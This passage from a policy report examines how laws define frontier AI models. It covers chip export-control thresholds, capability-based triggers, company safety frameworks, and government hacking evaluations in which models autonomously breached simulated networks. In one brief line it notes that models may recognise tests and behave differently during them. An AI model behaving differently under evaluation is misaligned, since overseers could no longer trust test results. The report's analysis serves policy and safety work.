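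### Whether the redesigns defeated the rule

The A800 and H800 are the best evidence that companies can avoid a technical threshold by redesigning a product. The chips kept the performance that mattered most for AI and stayed outside the rule for about a year. In 2023 the agency concluded that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily).

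On the opposite reading, a threshold is supposed to leave weaker products on sale. The agency said it didn't want to interfere unduly with commercial trade, and a chip that falls below the limit because it is worse is an intended result of such a rule. This reading fits the H20 when the concern is training, because Nvidia had made the chip much less capable for that purpose. A buyer would need about 6,700 H20s to match the TPP of 1,000 H100s, plus the buildings, power and networking to run them.

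The H20 was hardly weaker for some tasks that involve running models. The 2023 definition measured the performance that training needs most. Developers then began to get better results by letting models reason for longer, which made memory speed more important. The agency's 2026 rule lists both training and running advanced models as threats. By that standard, the H20 exposed a gap in the definition, which officials took about 17 months to close.

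A stricter threshold might not have kept computing power from China, because buyers had alternatives. In a comment that the agency summarised in 2023, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the 2022 rule would shut out basic American products that no specific export control covers, and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace them. Similarly, if Nvidia couldn't sell the H20, a competitor such as Huawei could have sold chips in its place, though perhaps worse ones or fewer of them.

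Chinese buyers could also turn to smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods as Taiwanese even when they arrive through a third country. Those figures include ordinary servers, so the researchers infer the share of AI chips partly from prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit for shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia. SemiAnalysis sells data on this trade, and the estimate could be well off. But if it is roughly right, many Chinese buyers were getting chips that the definition already covered, so a better definition wouldn't have stopped them.

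## Rules triggered by what a model can do

Nvidia could design chips that avoided the export controls because officials had defined restricted chips by a few specifications, which only roughly predicted what a buyer could do with a chip. A capability-based trigger depends on what testers find a model can do, such as break into a company's network, regardless of how much computation its developer used. Few laws rely on capability-based triggers alone, but AI companies use them in their own safety policies, and California, New York and the EU have given those policies some legal force.

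### Absolute, relative and designated triggers

An absolute trigger applies to any model with a specified dangerous ability. President Biden's 2023 executive order had one alongside its compute threshold. Its examples were helping to make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a model met the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. A model that someone could easily modify to gain such an ability also met it. An absolute trigger doesn't have to change when the leading models improve, but it may have to change when defences improve.

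A relative trigger compares a model with others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". If the best of those models scores 60 on an agreed set of tests, any model that scores higher is a frontier model. Once a model that scores 70 has been widely deployed for 12 months, models that score between 60 and 70 no longer qualify, even though they have not changed.

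That does little harm at the Forum, an industry body that uses the definition to decide who can join, but in a law it would make a developer's duties depend on its competitors' release dates. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar one-year definition and acknowledge its problems. If progress slows, very few models will qualify, and if it speeds up, many will. A general score also misses a model that is mediocre at most things but dangerous in one field, so they suggest a rule could add separate thresholds for particular risks.

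How far a rule lets a model lag behind the most advanced ones greatly affects which models it covers. The EU's test, that a model must "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, allows little lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders at hacking, and has since measured smaller gaps. On that evidence, a rule covering models up to a year behind the leaders in hacking ability would include the best open-weight models, but the EU's wording might not.

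The third design is designation, in which an official weighs several criteria. The European Commission can designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria it must consider.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Input |
| Quality or size of the training data | Input |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy | Input |
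| Types of input and output, such as text or images | Design |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Capability |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Use |
| Number of registered end users | Use |

Only one of the seven criteria directly concerns what the model can do, and the Act doesn't say how much weight each carries. The Commission can therefore designate a model that falls just below one threshold, and a developer can't be sure in advance whether it will. The criteria based on how widely a model is used are better suited to some risks than others. They help identify models whose faults could do widespread damage because, for example, 10,000 businesses rely on them. They are less helpful for the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon, because that risk can come from a single malicious user.

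American writers have proposed something similar. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) notes that California and New York have no explicit power to designate a model below their compute threshold, and he wants a federal law that allows it. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that Congress direct CAISI, the federal testing centre, to write a capability-based definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly.

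A law could also cover models whose abilities and risks regulators don't yet understand, and stop covering each model once they do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this with American chemicals law, which treats a substance as new until it appears on an official list. Unknown abilities and risks are one of the main reasons for worrying about the most advanced models, so the approach fits that concern, but someone would still have to decide when regulators knew enough.

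### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that calls for stronger security and limits on use when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table paraphrases three thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and one from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi describes.

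| Company | Area | A model crosses the threshold if it can... |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| Anthropic | New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Anthropic | Research | Replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or cause AI progress to accelerate dramatically |
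| OpenAI | Hacking ("Critical") | Find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance |

Anthropic defines "dramatically" as double the earlier pace of AI progress, and it must be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase. If developers would normally get a ninefold improvement in a year, from three times the compute and methods three times as efficient, double the pace means two years' improvement in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Although the threshold is exact, to apply it Anthropic would have to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, and separate AI's contribution from the effect of extra staff and chips.

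Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. A company can apply its own policy this way, but the policy doesn't give a legislature a pass mark to write into law.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have a framework that includes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. New York's amended RAISE Act is similar. In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, and those who follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act.

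California's legislators let each company set its own threshold for when a model is too capable. The company can change that threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The February version separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, because careless developers might overtake a careful one that paused alone. GovAI thinks admitting such limits is better than leaving in promises that a company won't follow. That is reasonable for a voluntary policy, but a law that enforces only the promises a company makes gives the company a reason to promise less.

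Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document it publishes for California, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says this framework has a tiered system for evaluating models on hacking, on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and on sabotage and loss of control. SB 53 therefore gives legal force to the framework, but probably not to the industry-wide recommendations in the voluntary policy.

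### The case for testing the danger itself

Supporters of capability-based triggers want rules to depend on how dangerous a model is. An absolute trigger for hacking would cover an efficient model that can plan attacks on power grids, even if it was trained with too few operations to fall under the American laws. It would leave out a much larger model that translates well but can't program. Maldonado calls the burden on harmless models a "compliance tax" and expects it to reach more of them. She cites Epoch AI's projections of roughly 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

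The best evidence that officials can directly test for a danger comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

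| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of running the model | – | $429 | $168 |

Luck is unlikely to explain these results, because a model with a 75 percent success rate would have only about a 3 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The outcome also needs little interpretation, since a model either takes over the network or doesn't. AISI says the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking.

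The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI ran it with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A company that watches its systems closely might have caught the models.

Results from another tester, Irregular, look less clear-cut. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none at the top level, "Elite". A law that covered any model able to take over a network like Zero Energy would apply to GPT-6 Astra, but one that covered only models able to solve an Elite challenge wouldn't. Irregular still found a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two testers agree that the models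 are improving and disagree only about where a pass mark would fall.

Hacking is also unusually easy to test. To test whether a model helps students make a biological weapon, by contrast, testers have to use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks or written questions, because letting students try would be unsafe. They then have to judge how well the substitutes predict whether the model would help with a real weapon.

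### How the setup changes the score

A model's test score depends on the software around it, including its tools, its instructions and how it keeps notes during a long task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. A law that applied to models scoring above 80 percent would cover Astra only if it was tested with the adapted setup.

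The adapted setup shows the danger better, because a determined attacker would also look for the setup that works best. Heim and Koessler also want testers to use fine-tuning and other improvements to bring out a model's full abilities. But a developer that runs its own tests has little reason to search hard for a setup that would bring it new duties, and an inspector would struggle to prove that a better one existed. The standard setup is easier to check and treats every developer alike. A legislature could use the standard setup and lower the threshold to leave a margin, but it would have to guess how much margin each model needs.

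Whether a law covers a model can also depend on how many times the model is tested. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an earlier simulated attack, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the law covered any model that can complete the attack, one success would be enough to bring a model under it. A model with a 30 percent success rate has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a company that wanted to avoid the law would prefer to run the test once. If the law instead required success at least half the time, ten attempts would be too few to measure this reliably, because a model with a 50 percent success rate would still succeed three or fewer times in about one in six sets of ten attempts.

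The law also has to specify whether testers leave a model's safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If models were tested with safeguards on, a developer could avoid the rule by training its model to refuse more requests, although someone who stole the model might be able to train the refusals away. It makes more sense to test the model without safeguards and then require good ones if it exceeds the capability threshold.

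Models may also recognise tests and behave differently during them, so a low score doesn't prove that an ability is absent.

### Removing an ability, or only its traces

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. If a law had covered only models that scored above 85 percent on that test, removing the material would also have exempted the model.

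A lower test score might be what the legislature wanted. If the model really is less useful to attackers, the developer has made the product safer, much as the retailer in the self-checkout example makes a real change when it hires cashiers. But the developer could lower the score by a similar amount by removing only the material that resembles the test questions. The model would then do worse on the test but be just as helpful to an attacker who asked for something slightly different.

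A regulator could tell these apart by giving the model hacking tasks that the developer has never seen. If the score falls by about as much on those as on the original test, the ability has probably shrunk. The regulator could also retrain the model briefly on hacking material and test it again. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can do the same, because it is an open-weight model. If a few hours of training restored the old score, the removal would do little to stop a skilled attacker, though it might still stop someone who doesn't know how to retrain a model.

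Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33 percent on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking, but a threshold of 85 percent would have exempted it because the developer had made it slightly worse than it could have been.

### When to test, and how long a result lasts

A capability-based trigger comes too late to make developers protect a model from theft during training. It works better for rules that apply just before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched it in the middle of the month. If a law had required test results before launch, the tests themselves would not have caused a long delay. However, AISI tested a pre-release version and didn't publish its findings until 1 December.

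Small changes to a model after a test can make the result out of date. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while the first version completed it in 3. The later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. Each version had only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so some of the difference could be chance. But a law that exempted models with a success rate below 50 percent would have exempted the first version and not the second, even though both had the same product name.

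Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. Heim and Koessler think retesting every small variation would be impractical. They would retest periodically as models improve, and whenever a developer starts a new family of models.

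Tests also become outdated as models improve. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and both Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last much longer. Running it costs little compared with building it, and one successful attempt used about $50 of computing.

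A test that every new model passes can still be useful for an absolute trigger. If the legislature cares whether a model can take over a hardened network, the existing test is enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can. A relative trigger constantly needs new tests, because a test on which all the leading models score 100 percent can't rank them.

American regulators may find it hard to replace tests fast enough. To replace a test written into its regulations, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says takes between several months and several years. The paper gives the example of American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, which used a measure of theoretical speed. Ordinary computers kept passing the threshold, so the government raised it repeatedly. The measure eventually became obsolete, and for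 several years the controls were ineffective at best.

An agency could avoid that procedure by leaving the test out of the regulation and choosing one case by case. It would also have reason to keep the test's tasks secret, because developers could train their models on published ones. But a company that hasn't seen the test can't check whether the rule covers its model, so it loses much of the certainty a rule is meant to provide.

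### Who runs the tests

A developer knows its model best and can test it earliest, but it also has a stake in the result. Companies don't always choose the convenient answer, as OpenAI showed when it rated its own GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and then delayed public access. But a legal trigger would make an honest rating more burdensome for the developer. There are signs of a similar problem under New York City's hiring law, where auditors reported that some employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it.

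Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Of the main non-profit testers, METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Developers take part voluntarily and have a lot of control over the terms, and a tester that publishes an embarrassing finding may worry about being refused access to the next model.

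Paying testers differently could reduce this pressure. Brundage and colleagues discuss having insurers pay them, or paying them from a fund that a regulator administers, but don't recommend a particular arrangement, since there is little evidence about which works. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to get independent evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. As of January 2026, Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed it.

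Governments could do more of the testing themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release. OpenAI would benefit because government tests would also apply to its competitors, but the officials running them would not depend on a developer for their pay. They would still need legal access to the models, which some federal bills of 2026 would provide.

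### Compute as the filter, tests as the decision

Heim and Koessler propose using compute and capability thresholds in two stages. A compute threshold would first identify the models that need a closer look. Their developers would have to notify the government, test the models and take a few precautions, such as protecting the models against theft. Capability thresholds would then determine which further measures a developer must take. If the tests show that a model isn't dangerous, its developer could drop the precautions that proved unnecessary.

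The reasoning is that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and heavier duties should depend on a more accurate one. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency fully assesses the ecological risk of a contaminant only if its concentration exceeds a set level. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society.

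Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as largely following this two-stage design. Notification and testing duties come first, and the code of practice can then vary the safeguards according to the test results. SB 53 has a similar first stage, with an added revenue criterion, but leaves the second stage to thresholds that companies write themselves.

A made-up example shows the filter's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 12 of them dangerous. Sixty models are above the compute threshold, including nine of the dangerous ones. Testers correctly identify 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones. The figures below are rounded.

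| | Compute threshold only | Test every model | Compute filter, then tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 0 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Dangerous models covered | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Dangerous models missed | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless models covered | 51 | 49 | 3 |

Testing every model catches more dangerous models than the other two designs, but it takes far more work than today's evaluators could do. It also flags almost as many harmless models as the compute threshold alone covers, because even a small error rate produces many false alarms across nearly a thousand models. The two-stage design subjects almost no harmless models to the heavier duties, but it misses four dangerous models, the most of the three designs. The filter never sends three of them to the testers, and the testers misjudge the fourth.

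The main objection to the design is that the filter misses some models that fall below it, and better tests can't fix this. Ansari still considers training compute a useful way to pick out models for scrutiny, but says it does little to govern what happens once a model is in use. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

The filter may also let through too many models. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. With a few hundred evaluators, that would leave only one or two for each model. Regulators could raise the threshold to match their capacity, but would then miss more of the efficient models.

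A power to designate models below the threshold would fill part of the gap. If a security researcher found that a small model could break into hardened networks, a regulator could order tests without waiting for a new compute threshold. In the example, finding two of the three missed models this way would raise the number of models tested from 60 to 62 and reduce the number of dangerous models missed to about two. California and New York have no such power, so neither state's frontier-model law would require a developer to show anyone its test results, even if it released a small model it knew to be dangerous.
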